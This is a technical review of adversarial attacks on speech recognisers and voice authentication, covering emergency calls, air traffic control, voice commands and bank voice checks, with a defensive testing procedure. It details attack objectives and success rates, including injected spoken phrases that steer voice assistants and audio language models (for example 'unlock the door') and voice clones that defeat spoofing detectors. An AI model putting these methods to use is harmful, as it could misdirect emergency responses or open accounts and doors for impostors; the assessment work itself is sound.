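The small number of recorded incidents is also weak evidence that failures are rare. Banks rarely publish their internal audits, as Kamel and colleagues note, and when a roadside detector misses a shot, nobody may notice. On the other hand, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice they are parts of longer pipelines. A perturbation that fools the model may fail against the whole system, so an assessor should attack the system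 as installed.

Simple attacks can cause only some of the harms in the table. Playing a recorded siren can trigger a false detection, and a voice clone may let an impostor in, but neither hides a real siren or changes the address in someone else's call. The crude ways of doing that are loud noise and a covered microphone, which a self-test has some chance of detecting. The first attack to test for each harm is therefore the simplest one that could cause it. Computed attacks are worth an attacker's or assessor's effort where simple ones cannot cause the harm or the system already stops them.

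## Testing speech recognition used for commands and emergency calls

Emergency call centres have begun to use speech recognition, mostly for routine work. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 professionals surveyed thought it should start with tasks such as call transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. According to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026), one regional dispatch centre is phasing in AI for these calls, and Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) describes short-staffed centres doing the same. But people misjudge emergencies, so a system on a non-emergency line still has to recognise "he's stopped breathing". Seattle's fire department went further, using AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years,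 according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

Air traffic control is at an earlier stage. Pilots read instructions back so that the controller can catch mistakes, and *SCOPE* (2026) presents a language-model framework for monitoring these readbacks. *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation* (2026) adapts Whisper to 963 transmissions from Daytona Beach International Airport and suggests uses in archives, safety analysis and situational awareness. An error in a live readback monitor needs correcting at once, unlike one in an archive. Clinical dictation falls between the two, since a note that loses the "not" in "do not give penicillin" may mislead someone months later. Spoken commands to vehicles and machines leave the least time for correction, because no one reads the transcript before the machine acts.

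No one seems to have published an attack test on an air traffic speech recogniser since mid-2024. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) ran trials in a car but recorded on a laptop, so they did not test the car's own recogniser. They leave medical vocabulary to later work. Most of the results below come from general-purpose models and recordings of people reading books aloud, so they cannot give a failure rate for a dispatch centre or a cockpit.

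Tests of public models are still relevant because specialised systems often start from those models. The Daytona Beach study lightly retrains the large version of Whisper on local speech. *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025) compared 12 recognisers on 480 recordings of conversations between emergency medical technicians and bystanders, and chose the small and medium Whisper models. Nafez and colleagues found that attacks built on public models worked on privately retrained versions.

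### How an attack controls a transcript

Whisper's decoder stops writing when it chooses a marker for the end of the text. To force a transcript, the attacker writes out the target tokens t₁ … tₙ, with the end marker last, and solves

minimise −Σᵢ wᵢ log P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁, h(x + d), c)

At each position, the attacker gives the decoder the target text so far and reads the probability of the next target token. The attacker then uses the gradient to change the sound so that these probabilities rise together. The weights wᵢ let the attacker give more weight to the first token, which Olivier and Raj found hardest to change.

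This is probably because the decoder uses the preceding words to predict the next one. If the target is "disable the alarm", the word "alarm" is already plausible after "disable the", so the perturbation needs to contribute little. No words come before "disable" to make it more likely, so the perturbation alone has to outweigh the real speech at that point. The end marker is also important because without it the decoder could go on to transcribe what the person really said.

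Forcing a blank transcript is the same problem with a single target token, the end marker. Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 attack in which a 0.64-second sound placed before speech silenced Whisper more than 97% of the time. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) found that on smaller models an attacker can make such a sound less audible and keep most of its effect. Blank transcripts are easy to notice unless the service also receives many silent calls.

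To degrade a transcript, the attacker needs no target text. Write p ⊕ x for a short sound p followed by speech x. The GhostPrefix attack looks for the sound that moves the encoder's features furthest from their normal values:

maximise ‖h(p ⊕ x) − h(x)‖²

The attack develops one sound using many recordings, so that the sound also works on speech the attacker has never heard. Lowering the probability of the correct words worked poorly because those words differ in every recording. The attack produced word error rates of about 100% on six Whisper models and 151% to 181% on two models from Meta's Omnilingual family that use a language model as their decoder.

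### A short sound that inserts words

GhostPrefix can also put a phrase in front of the speaker's real words. The target is the attacker's phrase followed by the model's own transcript of the unaltered speech. Including that transcript in the target penalises any sound that garbles the speaker's words, so the output still reads naturally. This may be the worst case for an emergency service, because a false first sentence such as "he has a gun" would be followed by a true address.

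Liu and colleagues had full access to each model and optimised a separate sound for each one, about one second long. The table gives the ranges of success across models.

| Aim | As a file | Office | Apartment | Car at 40–50 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a phrase | 92–100% | 91–95% | 84–92% | 77–83% |
| Replace the whole transcript | 84–99.6% | 90–97% | 85–92% | 73% |

The tests using audio files covered 13 models for insertion and eight for replacement, but the tests using played audio covered only one to three. In the file tests, inserting a phrase also changed 10% to 21% of the words after it on Whisper models, and under 5% on the others.

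Indoors, the attacker's loudspeaker stood 20 centimetres from the victim's laptop for attacks that inserted a phrase and 10 centimetres away for attacks that replaced the transcript. In the car, it was near the driver's seat, with the laptop on the passenger seat. These trials show that the sounds still work when played through a loudspeaker, unlike those of most older attacks, but they give little evidence about whether a stranger could attack from across the room or from the next lane. The team did not test whether the sounds transfer to commercial recognisers.

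The sounds imitate a phone notification or a car horn. Listeners rated them 2.4 to 2.9 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.1 for real background sounds, so people nearby may notice something odd without suspecting an attack. The team also cites Zoom's transcription of the same scene, which did not include the inserted phrase, as evidence of stealth. But Zoom uses a different recogniser, so the omission is stronger evidence that the attack failed to transfer than that a person would miss it.

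In the same demonstration, someone asked an open-source voice assistant for the capital of the United States. The sound made the recogniser insert "Give me a wrong answer" before the question, and the assistant answered "Albuquerque". In another demonstration, a meeting summary included a cancellation that nobody had announced. In both cases the recogniser passed false text to a language model, which treated it as something a person had said.

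### Models that take speech directly

Some newer assistants skip the transcript and feed the encoder's features straight into a language model. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) attacked one of these, Qwen2-Audio, whose encoder comes from the large version of Whisper. They assumed the attacker has the encoder but cannot see the language model or its safety training, which is realistic when a company builds a private product on a public encoder.

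The attack starts with synthetic speech of the command, say "unlock the door". The encoder turns it into a series of target features, one list of numbers for each moment. The attacker then looks for one perturbation d that, added to almost any recording, makes the features point in the same direction as the target's:

minimise the average over moments t of 1 − cos(hₜ(x + d), hₜ(target))

The cosine of two lists of numbers is 1 when they point in the same direction. If the match is close enough, the language model receives roughly the same input as if someone had spoken the command. The search takes 30,000 steps, none of which requires running the language model. At the speed Ziv and colleagues measured, it would take about an hour on one graphics card.

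Each perturbation was tested on 1,000 recordings from each of three collections. On average, the system's output matched "unlock the door" word for word in 92.6% of cases, "I will delete your data" in 91.5% and the wake phrase "Hey Qwen" in 72.8%. Random noise of the same maximum size never produced any of these phrases. In the collection with telephone-style sound, the success rate for "unlock the door" was 97.7%.

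Ziv and colleagues did not play the attack aloud, and they support their claim that it is hard to hear with spectrograms rather than listening tests. They measured whether the model wrote the command but did not connect the model to anything that could carry it out. An assessor of a voice-controlled door would have to test whether the command is carried out, because a confirmation prompt or a missing permission could still stop the attack. Safety training in the language model may not stop it, since the features the model receives resemble an ordinary request.

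### Rebuilding the speech

The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* makes a transcript wrong without adding noise to the speech. It first converts a recording into the features of WavLM, a public speech model. It then alters those features slightly and uses a vocoder, a network that turns features into sound, to generate the speech again:

new speech = V(E(x) + δ), with ‖δ‖ no more than a tenth of ‖E(x)‖

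E is WavLM, V is the vocoder and δ is the change to the features. The attacker feeds the resulting audio file to the small Whisper model, measures the probability of the correct transcript, and adjusts δ to lower it. A second term in the loss penalises jitter and hiss. Fifty rounds take about 10 seconds per utterance.

Limiting how much each audio sample may change does not constrain this attack. Even with no perturbation (δ = 0), the vocoder would produce a waveform that differs from the original sample by sample while sounding much the same. Testing every perturbation below a certain size therefore does not cover this attack. Whisper models trained against ordinary perturbations still got 67% to 71% of words wrong, only slightly better than the 75% for the version without that training.

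The attack also worked on models that were not used to build it. Word error rates reached 53% on Whisper's large version, 42% on a wav2vec 2.0 model and 40% on HuBERT, another CTC recogniser. The rate was 78% in the physical trial. Ten volunteers compared original and altered clips and heard no difference in 86% of pairs.

This attack needs the complete utterance before it can start, so it cannot alter what someone else is saying aloud in a room. It suits an attacker who supplies the audio, such as a hoax caller with a prepared recording, or who controls the link between caller and recogniser. It makes the transcript wrong but does not let the attacker choose what the new transcript says. A call-taker listening to the call would still hear the correct words despite the wrong transcript, but on an automated line no one is listening.

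### Predicting what the speaker will say next

An attacker who wants to disrupt recognition of live speech has to prepare the perturbation before hearing the words it will cover. *Hearing the Unspoken* presents an attack that transcribes the first one to four seconds of speech and uses the language model Llama 3 to predict what follows. A generator network then uses the audio and the text to produce a three-second perturbation for the upcoming speech. With the perturbation 20 dB below the speech, the word error rate of a wav2vec 2.0 model rose from 2.05% to 35.63%.

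That best result assumes that the attacker needs no time to compute, although the real computation took 0.6 seconds on average. The published results include delays, and they shrink the benefit of the text a good deal. These are the word error rates averaged over the four listening times:

| Delay | With text | Sound only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 15.6% |
| 0.5 seconds | 19.2% | 17.1% |
| 1 second | 17.0% | 14.2% |

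The reason for the benefit is also unclear. When the researchers replaced the forecast with the recogniser's transcript of the words that actually came next, the attack became weaker at every listening time without delay, so the benefit probably does not come from predicting the words correctly. The study was entirely digital.

The attack had almost no effect on the small Whisper model. *Hearing the Unspoken* suggests that Whisper's decoder can use surrounding words to fill in a short stretch of damaged speech, whereas CTC models predict an output for each frame separately. If so, Whisper's use of context protects it from this attack but also makes it vulnerable to GhostPrefix, in which a false opening influences every token that follows. A recogniser that resists one of these attacks may be vulnerable to the other, so an assessor needs to test both.

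### Which sounds change most easily?

In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied which words an attacker can most easily swap. They altered recordings of 109 speakers to make DeepSpeech, the older recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked, output 16 chosen phrases, including "call emergency services". The attack used full access to DeepSpeech. They report that vowels drift towards the neutral sound at the start of "about" and that consonants replace one another. Hissing sounds such as "s" and "sh", and pairs such as "b" and "p", were the least stable in their account.

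Their figures, however, measure whether speaker verification still recognises the speaker, not how often one sound turns into another. On this measure, sentence length seems to matter more than which sounds the sentence contains. "Shhh she sees the sea fish" is almost all hisses, yet at least 99% of speakers still matched their own voices. With "Do go big bag dig", a chain of "b", "d" and "g" sounds, 100% did. With a 19-word sentence, the rate fell to 44% on one verification model.

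An assessor therefore cannot take a list of risky sounds from this study. Pairs of words that people already confuse, such as "fifteen" and "fifty", are a sensible place to start testing, but the attacks above can replace a whole sentence with another that sounds nothing like it.

### Why word error rate misleads

If a recogniser transcribes "do not descend" as "do descend", it drops one word of three, which gives a word error rate of 33% and reverses the meaning. The examples below are invented.

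| Spoken | Transcript | Word error rate | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| do not descend | do descend | 33% | Aircraft leaves a safe height |
| forty Mill Lane | fourteen Mill Lane | 33% | Crew goes to the wrong house |
| he is not breathing | he is breathing | 25% | Call gets a lower priority |
| um yes please send an ambulance | yes please send an ambulance | 17% | None |
| stop | (nothing) | 100% | Machine keeps moving |
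| (nothing) | unlock the door | Undefined | Door opens |

The last row has no error rate because nobody spoke, so the formula would divide by zero. Serious errors also barely change the rate in a long call. One wrong house number in a 400-word call adds 0.25 percentage points, and an inserted "he has a gun" adds one point. The vocoder attack's 78% looks far worse, but a dispatcher would probably see at once that such a transcript is useless, while a single false sentence in an otherwise clean transcript would give them no such warning.

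Even without an attacker, systems with similar error rates can make different kinds of errors. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compared nine dictation set-ups and recommends reporting wrong, missing and extra words separately. The set-up with the lowest error rate on quiet and whispered English also produced text for every clip that contained no speech. On an emergency line, this fault could turn a silent call into a false report.

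### Scoring by dangerous changes of meaning

A better score for safety counts the recordings in which the transcript could lead to harm:

dangerous change rate = recordings with a dangerous change of meaning / recordings tested

Before the test, the assessor writes down which changes to each phrase would be dangerous. Most involve a negation, an action, a number, a place or a person. An assessor who decides this afterwards may miss a dangerous change, because a strange transcript can look harmless to someone who knows what the speaker meant. People who normally act on the transcripts should score them, without knowing which recordings contain attacks. If software acts on the text, the assessor runs the software and scores what it does. The emergency medical study also calls for separately evaluating the symptoms that software extracts from a conversation.

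Suppose two recognisers each process 200 attacked recordings of ten words each. The first makes 240 word errors, a rate of 12%, but only two dangerous changes. The second makes 80 word errors, a rate of 4%, but 14 dangerous changes. The second is the worse choice for a control room because it makes more dangerous changes, despite its lower word error rate.

The dangerous changes differ in severity, so counting each kind separately is safer than combining them in one weighted total. The weights are usually guesses, and the total can improve because minor delays fell sharply, even if an error unlocked a door. The word error rate is still useful as a warning, since a sudden rise means that something has changed.

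### A test procedure

The assessor starts from the table of harms and chooses perhaps 20 to 50 critical phrases, each paired with a dangerous counterpart, such as "he is not breathing" with "he is breathing", or "stop" with silence. Several people record each phrase over the channel the product will use, such as a telephone line, a radio or a vehicle cabin. The set should also include recordings of silence and, for emergency calls, whispering, because a caller may be hiding from an intruder. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, one set-up got 61.1% of whispered words wrong, nearly all by leaving them out, while another that cut the audio at the speaker's pauses missed 1.8%. Before testing any attack, the assessor runs all the recordings through the complete system to find the errors it makes without one.

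Digital attacks come next, because they are quick and repeatable. With access to the model, the assessor tries to make it hear each phrase as its dangerous counterpart, miss the phrase, or transcribe it wrongly, and separately tests short sounds that insert words before the phrase. Testing a single perturbation size gives only a pass or a fail, so the assessor learns more by increasing the size until the first dangerous change appears and recording the signal-to-noise ratio at that point. The vocoder attack needs its own measure, such as whether listeners still transcribe the speech correctly.

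Many suppliers will not share their model, and real attackers usually lack access to it too, so the test also needs attacks built on other models. *Time Shuffle* (Deng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows how much weaker these attacks can be. Its method shuffles tiny pieces of audio within each speech sound while searching for a perturbation, to make the result less dependent on one model. The perturbations produced a word error rate of 170% on the wav2vec model used to build them and about 25% on two other recognisers, compared with 2% to 3% for clean speech.

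Models that recognise only a fixed list of spoken commands did worse. Models that the attacker had not used mislabelled 56% to 59% of 350 recordings covering 35 commands. Part of that is ordinary error, since one of the two models mislabelled 14% of clean recordings. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) builds attacks that produce chosen commands, such as "turn on airplane mode", without querying the target recogniser. The assessor should build attacks on at least one CTC model, one encoder-decoder model and, above all, the public model the product is based on, if it is known, and then transfer them to the product.

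The assessor plays attacks through loudspeakers only after the digital tests. The set should include every attack that worked digitally, as well as the simplest attack, which is to play the command spoken in a normal voice. Distance, direction, background noise and, in a vehicle, speed should vary across the range expected in use, since room effects can determine whether an attack works. The assessor plays a clean recording after every few attacks to check that errors caused by a badly placed microphone are not counted as successful attacks.

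For each failure, the log records the phrase, the attack, what the attacker had to know, the route and distance, the transcript, what the system did next and whether a person could have stopped it. Sorting the log by severity of consequence places one inserted "unlock the door" command above fifty garbled greetings. The log also shows which failures an attacker can cause with only public models and a cheap loudspeaker. These deserve attention before failures that require access to the product's internals.

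### Usual mistakes

A weak attack can make any recogniser look robust. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, a standard gradient attack with access to the whole recording and the correct transcript raised the word error rate to at most 17%, less than the live attack did, even though the live attack had to guess. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so the standard attack was probably weaker than it could have been. When a digital attack with full access fails, the assessor should first suspect the attack and try more steps, other starting points and a larger perturbation.

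Strict definitions of attack success can also hide failures. Liu and colleagues count a replaced transcript as a success only if it matches the target exactly, and Ziv and colleagues allow differences only in capitals, punctuation and spacing. But a voice assistant may well act on "unlock door" when the attacker wanted "unlock the door". The exact-match rate would then understate how often the attack works, so the assessor has to score the assistant's action.

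Some failures blamed on attacks also happen without them. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) notes that Whisper sometimes adds text in silent passages and after the recording has ended. The paper counts inserted words as a separate part of the word error rate, which makes these additions visible. Without a test on unaltered audio, an assessor cannot tell whether an attack caused a false command or the system made it up, although the system needs fixing in either case.

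Repeated playbacks can also make a test seem broader than it is. Each group of 30 recordings in the GhostPrefix car trial came from playing three attack sounds ten times each with the same sample of speech. This measures how reliably those three sounds work in one car, but not whether the results would hold for another sound, driver or car. Testers therefore usually learn more by adding new phrases and speakers than by repeating playbacks.

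## Testing voice authentication and deciding how far to rely on it

Unlike speech recognition, voice authentication can fail even when every word is right, because the wrong person or a computer may be speaking. An assessor has to measure how often the system accepts impostors and rejects customers, and then decide what access, if any, a matching voice should give.

### From enrolment to a decision

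A speaker verification system compares the customer's stored embedding, e, typically averaged over several enrolment phrases, with an embedding of the caller's speech, c. Most systems use the cosine of the angle between the two:

score = (e · c) / (‖e‖ ‖c‖)

The dot product e · c multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. Dividing it by the lengths of e and c makes the score depend only on their directions. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If e is (3, 4) and c is (4, 3), the score is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. If c is (4, −3), the score is 0. Training adjusts the network so that embeddings of the same person's recordings point in similar directions.

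To set the threshold, an engineer compares many pairs of recordings from different people and chooses a score that very few pairs exceed. At a false match rate of 0.01%, the system wrongly accepts one in 10,000 of these comparisons. But the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes passwordless login, states in its test rules, *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), that this rate does not measure resistance to dedicated attacks.

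### Replay, voice clones and adversarial audio

The simplest dedicated attack is to replay a recording of the customer. The speaker check should accept it because the voice is the customer's own. If the system uses a fixed passphrase, the attacker needs a recording of that phrase or has to splice one together from other recordings. A recording is of little use if the system asks for a new random phrase on each call. A spoofing detector may also pick up traces of the loudspeaker, but there are none if the attacker feeds the recording into the call digitally.

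An attacker can make a voice clone say the random phrase, either by typing it into a text-to-speech tool or by speaking it into a voice conversion tool, which turns the attacker's speech into the victim's voice.

Adversarial audio is designed around the system's scores. If the system only checks the speaker's identity, the attacker can add a perturbation to any voice to raise its cosine similarity to the customer's. If the system only checks for synthetic speech, the attacker usually starts with a clone and hides the signs of synthesis. If it checks for both, the attacker must hide those signs without losing the resemblance to the customer.

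| Attack | Speaker check | Spoofing detector | Random phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Little help | May find loudspeaker traces | Strong obstacle |
| Voice clone | Partial help | Depends on the cloning tool | Little help |
| Adversarial audio built on a clone | Partial help | Attacker has designed around it | Helps if the attack takes long to compute |

### How often clones pass the speaker check

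In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained three free voice-cloning tools on 20 minutes of real speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers, then generated another 20 minutes per speaker with each tool. They tested the cloned speech against ECAPA-TDNN, a common research design for checking a speaker's identity, with its threshold set for a false match rate of 0.01%.

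| Cloning tool | Type | Clones accepted | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | Text to speech | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Text to speech | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC | Voice conversion | 43.1% | 0.558 |

Even the least successful tool produced clones that passed at more than 4,000 times the false match rate. A higher threshold would not solve the problem. Since about half the clones pass when their average score is between 0.56 and 0.60, the threshold was probably near 0.58. Raising it to 0.68 would still let through roughly half of the Bert-VITS2 clones. It would also reject many real customers, since two recordings of the same person typically score 0.6 to 0.8, according to Hong and colleagues.

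The paper's abstract says that clones easily bypass commercial systems, but the team tested a research model it had trained itself. The team gave every tool 20 minutes of speech, so the results do not show what an attacker could do with a short voice message. GPT-SoVITS is designed to work with half a minute to two minutes of speech and takes about 10 minutes to train. The test did not include a telephone line, which could change the scores of both clones and customers.

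### Adding a spoofing detector

A spoofing detector produces its own score for how likely the speech is to be live, with its own threshold. Usually, the system accepts a caller only if both the speaker check and the detector do. This makes attacks harder, but it also rejects more genuine callers. If the speaker check rejects 2% of genuine callers, the detector rejects 5% and their errors are independent, the system rejects 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%.

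Hong and colleagues also trained a detector on their clones. It combined XLS-R, a model that had already learned from 436,000 hours of speech in many languages, with AASIST, a network that looks for signs of spoofing. They then tested it on different kinds of speech:

| Test speech | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| New speakers, same three cloning tools | 0.83% |
| The same with background noise 10 dB below the speech | 16.24% |
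| Two public English collections from 2021 | 3.48% and 4.59% |
| Eight synthesis systems not used in training | 24.84% |

Training with added noise cut the error rate on noisy audio to 2.55%. Preparing a detector for new synthesis systems is harder. At an equal error rate of 24.84%, the detector misses about a quarter of the fake speech and rejects about a quarter of the real speech.

Detectors fail on unfamiliar fakes because training rewards them for using any difference that separates the real recordings from the fake ones they are given. Many speech synthesisers end with a vocoder, which can leave small jumps in phase or distort the resonances of the voice. A detector that can separate the training recordings by these flaws need not learn anything more general about human speech. Hong and colleagues found that many of the missed fakes came from high-quality diffusion models, which build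 speech by gradually removing noise. Their speech had natural rhythm, phase and breathing, so it lacked the flaws that the detector relied on.

The detector caught most of the fakes in the 2021 collections, which also came from other systems, so the results do not mean that it only memorised its three training tools. Its poorer results on the unfamiliar set seem to come from newer synthesis, or partly from the test itself. That set had only 326 clips, mostly from closed or demonstration-only systems, whose developers may have published their best examples. The recording conditions may have differed too.

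In another respect, the figures may be too optimistic. An equal error rate is calculated using a threshold chosen to suit each test set, but a bank has to fix its threshold before it knows which tools attackers will use. Its detector could therefore miss far more than a quarter of new fakes. Hong and colleagues say that new synthesis designs appear every month, while retraining takes months or years.

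### An attack on both checks at once

*Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) describes a black-box attack on the speaker check and the detector together. The attack starts with a clone made from as little as 10 seconds of the victim's speech and changes only the quiet parts of its spectrogram, where listeners are least likely to notice changes. It picks some of the quiet cells at random and silences them (masking), fills them with values calculated from louder moments before and after (interpolation), or mixes the two.

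Three settings control how quiet a cell must be and how many cells change. After each attempt, the attack sorts the settings tried so far into better and worse ones. It then looks for new settings θ with a high value of

l(θ) / g(θ)

where l is the probability of those settings among the better attempts and g their probability among the worse ones. This works if the target returns a score. If it returns only accept or reject, every failure counts as zero and the attack stops at the first success, so there is nothing to learn from along the way. The search is then little more than repeated guessing, and hiding the scores takes away much of its intelligence.

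Kamel and colleagues tested the attack on two speaker checks, X-Vectors and DeepSpeaker, each combined with three research detectors. One set of fakes came from ASVspoof 2019, a public collection. The other consisted of new clones of 40 speakers from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. These are the shares of attacks that passed both checks:

| Speaker check and detector | ASVspoof 2019 | LibriSpeech clones |
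|---|---|---|
| X-Vectors, RawNet2 | 97% | 100% |
| X-Vectors, RawGAT-ST | 93% | 100% |
| X-Vectors, RawPC-Darts | 82% | 92.5% |
| DeepSpeaker, RawNet2 | 59% | 93.5% |
| DeepSpeaker, RawGAT-ST | 71% | 93.5% |
| DeepSpeaker, RawPC-Darts | 30% | 66.5% |

The paper's abstract lists an attack success rate of 82% against systems that combine a speaker check with a detector. That is the lowest result for X-Vectors, but the lowest for DeepSpeaker is well below it. The abstract's 97.5% for speaker checks applies to DeepSpeaker alone, while X-Vectors alone accepted every attack. The 100% for detectors comes from RawNet2 and RawGAT-ST on the LibriSpeech clones. On ASVspoof 2019, the three detectors alone let through 87% to 96.3% of attacks.

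Component results like these cannot simply be multiplied to estimate how often attacks will fool the combined system. On ASVspoof 2019, 30% of attacks fooled DeepSpeaker and RawPC-Darts together. DeepSpeaker alone accepted 97.5% of attacks and RawPC-Darts alone passed 87%, which multiply to about 85%. Kamel and colleagues explain that changes strong enough to fool RawPC-Darts also reduce the recording's resemblance to the victim.

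The choice of attack matters just as much. A tester who tried interpolation alone against X-Vectors with RawPC-Darts would have reported a robust system, because that attack succeeded only 5% of the time. The mixed method succeeded 84.4% of the time against the same system.

The success rates also depend on allowing up to 100 attempts in each of the attack's three modes and counting a success on any of them. Many login systems would lock the account long before the 300th attempt, and Kamel and colleagues do not report how many attempts were usually needed. They also do not show how often the clones would have passed without any changes. Unaltered clones passed Hong and colleagues' speaker check 43% to 83% of the time, so the cloning alone may account for much of the attack's success.

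Microsoft's commercial speaker verification service, tested without a separate detector, let 98% of attacks through and recognised only 76% of genuine recordings. Attacks succeeded more often partly because the attacker could keep trying, but the result still suggests that a strict threshold gives little protection against good clones.

Simulated telephone and loudspeaker transmission barely affected the attack, which still had success rates of at least 99.5%. However, these tests covered only the speaker checks. The altered quiet parts are needed mainly to fool the detector, and compression might remove them, so it is not known whether the complete attack works over a real line.

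### What NIST and FIDO require

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), publication SP 800-63B-4 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that biometric comparison based on voice "SHALL NOT be used" in the systems it covers.

The rules apply to people logging in to US government systems over a network. They cover national security systems only if the responsible officials approve. They do not cover access to buildings, so they do not govern a voice-operated door. Banks and other private organisations may follow them voluntarily.

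Temoshok and colleagues give several reasons for limiting the use of all biometrics. A false match rate does not account for deliberate impersonation. A biometric comparison gives a probability, whereas a password or cryptographic key is either right or wrong. People's faces and voices are not secret, and few systems offer a good way to revoke a stolen biometric. Storing biometric data centrally also creates privacy risks.

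These reasons apply to faces as well, yet the rules allow face recognition if the system has a spoofing detector. The section containing the ban doesn't explain why the rules treat voice more strictly. One sensible reason, inferred from Hong and colleagues' results, would be that voice spoofing detectors perform poorly on new speech synthesis methods.

For permitted biometrics, the rules require a false match rate no higher than 1 in 10,000 in every demographic group. They recommend a spoof acceptance rate below 0.07 and a false non-match rate below 5%. The user must also have a physical authenticator, such as a security key or a phone holding a cryptographic key, and always have a non-biometric alternative.

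Even without the ban, another requirement would rule out most call-centre voice checks. When a central server compares biometrics, it must first authenticate the sensor or device and then receive the sample over an authenticated, protected channel, but an ordinary telephone call provides neither.

FIDO's certification for login devices permits voice, but the biometric data stay on the user's own device, where a match unlocks a cryptographic key. A thief with a perfect clone of the user's voice would still need the device. A FIDO certificate therefore does not show that a bank can safely recognise customers by voice over the telephone.

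| | NIST SP 800-63B-4 | FIDO certification for login devices |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Banned | Permitted |
| Ordinary impostors accepted | At most 0.01%, in every demographic group | At most 1% or 0.01% in the laboratory, depending on level |
| Spoof acceptance rate | Below 7%, recommended | At most 15% or 7% for each attack type, depending on level |
| Genuine users rejected | Below 5%, recommended | Below 7% or 5%, depending on level |
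| Physical device | Required | Built into the scheme |

At the levels with a 1% laboratory limit, the supplier must also submit its own evidence that the system meets a 0.01% limit. FIDO counts errors per transaction, which may include several attempts, so its rates are not quite the same as rates per comparison.

A FIDO laboratory tests 14 types of attack, each on 15 people with 10 transactions per person. To meet the 7% limit, the product may accept at most 10 of the 150 attacks of each type. A limit for each type is stricter than a limit on the average across types, because an excellent result against replayed recordings cannot make up for a poor one against cloned voices.

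The laboratory tests attacks from two levels of difficulty. Level A includes simple replay, and Level B includes recordings of a passphrase and cheap, readily available voice synthesisers. The laboratory does not test Level C, which assumes more than a week of expert work and covers more sophisticated synthesisers that learn from many speakers before specialists tune them to one person. But a tool like GPT-SoVITS, which needs only a minute or so of the victim's speech, must also have learned from many other voices, and training it on the victim's voice takes minutes. Cheap tools have probably made the boundary between the levels out of date. The FIDO Alliance expects to revise the levels as attacks become easier, and until then a buyer should ask which cloning tools the laboratory used.

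The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against the NIST rules, has published criteria for SP 800-63B-4, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. Services certified under the previous revision may wait until their next three-yearly assessment to move to the new one. An assessor therefore has to check which revision a certificate covers before treating it as evidence of compliance with the voice ban.

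### What a 7% spoof acceptance rate means

A rate of 7% sounds low, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 0.07 and n = 10, this is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. The table compares that result with other rates from this section.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
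|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, ordinary false match limit | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 7%, stricter spoof limit | 7% | 30% | 52% | 97% |
| 15%, looser FIDO limit | 15% | 56% | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| 43.1%, RVC clones in Hong and colleagues' test | 43% | 94% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |

Five and ten attempts are realistic numbers. For the biometrics it permits, NIST allows five consecutive failures, or ten if the system has an adequate spoofing detector. After that, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt, and it must switch off the biometric after 50 consecutive failures, or 100 with a detector. NIST recommends resetting the count after a successful login, so an attacker could make a few attempts, wait for the real customer to log in and start again.

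Ten independent attempts, each with a 7% chance of success, would give an attacker a 52% chance of passing at least once, but real attempts are not independent. If clones of 7% of customers always pass and clones of everyone else always fail, ten attempts on a randomly chosen customer still have a 7% chance of success. If the attacker instead learns from each response, the chance may be higher than 52%. An assessor can find out which case is closer by attacking each test customer several times and recording the results for each person.

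Limits on failed attempts per account also do little against an attacker who spreads attempts across many accounts. At a 7% success rate, one attempt on each of 1,000 accounts would open about 70 of them, and no account would record more than one failure. The physical authenticator helps because a remote attacker would have to obtain 1,000 devices. It helps less if someone steals a phone that serves as the authenticator and also contains recordings of its owner's voice.

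### Should voice count as proof of identity?

Access is the first argument for keeping voice authentication, but it mainly supports offering a service by telephone, which need not identify people by their voices. Some customers have no smartphone or reliable internet connection and bank by telephone. A blind customer, or one with limited use of their hands, may find speaking easier than reading a code or typing a password. But a voice check can also fail people whose speech has changed through illness, and it is useless to those who cannot speak. A telephone service could instead ask customers to repeat a code spoken by a security device, for example.

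A fair comparison must also include what a bank would use instead of voice authentication. A thief who has bought the answer to a security question gets through every time, while a cloned voice sometimes fails. Codes sent over the telephone network are also imperfect. NIST still permits them but classes them as restricted, so an organisation that uses them must offer an alternative and plan for when they are no longer acceptable.

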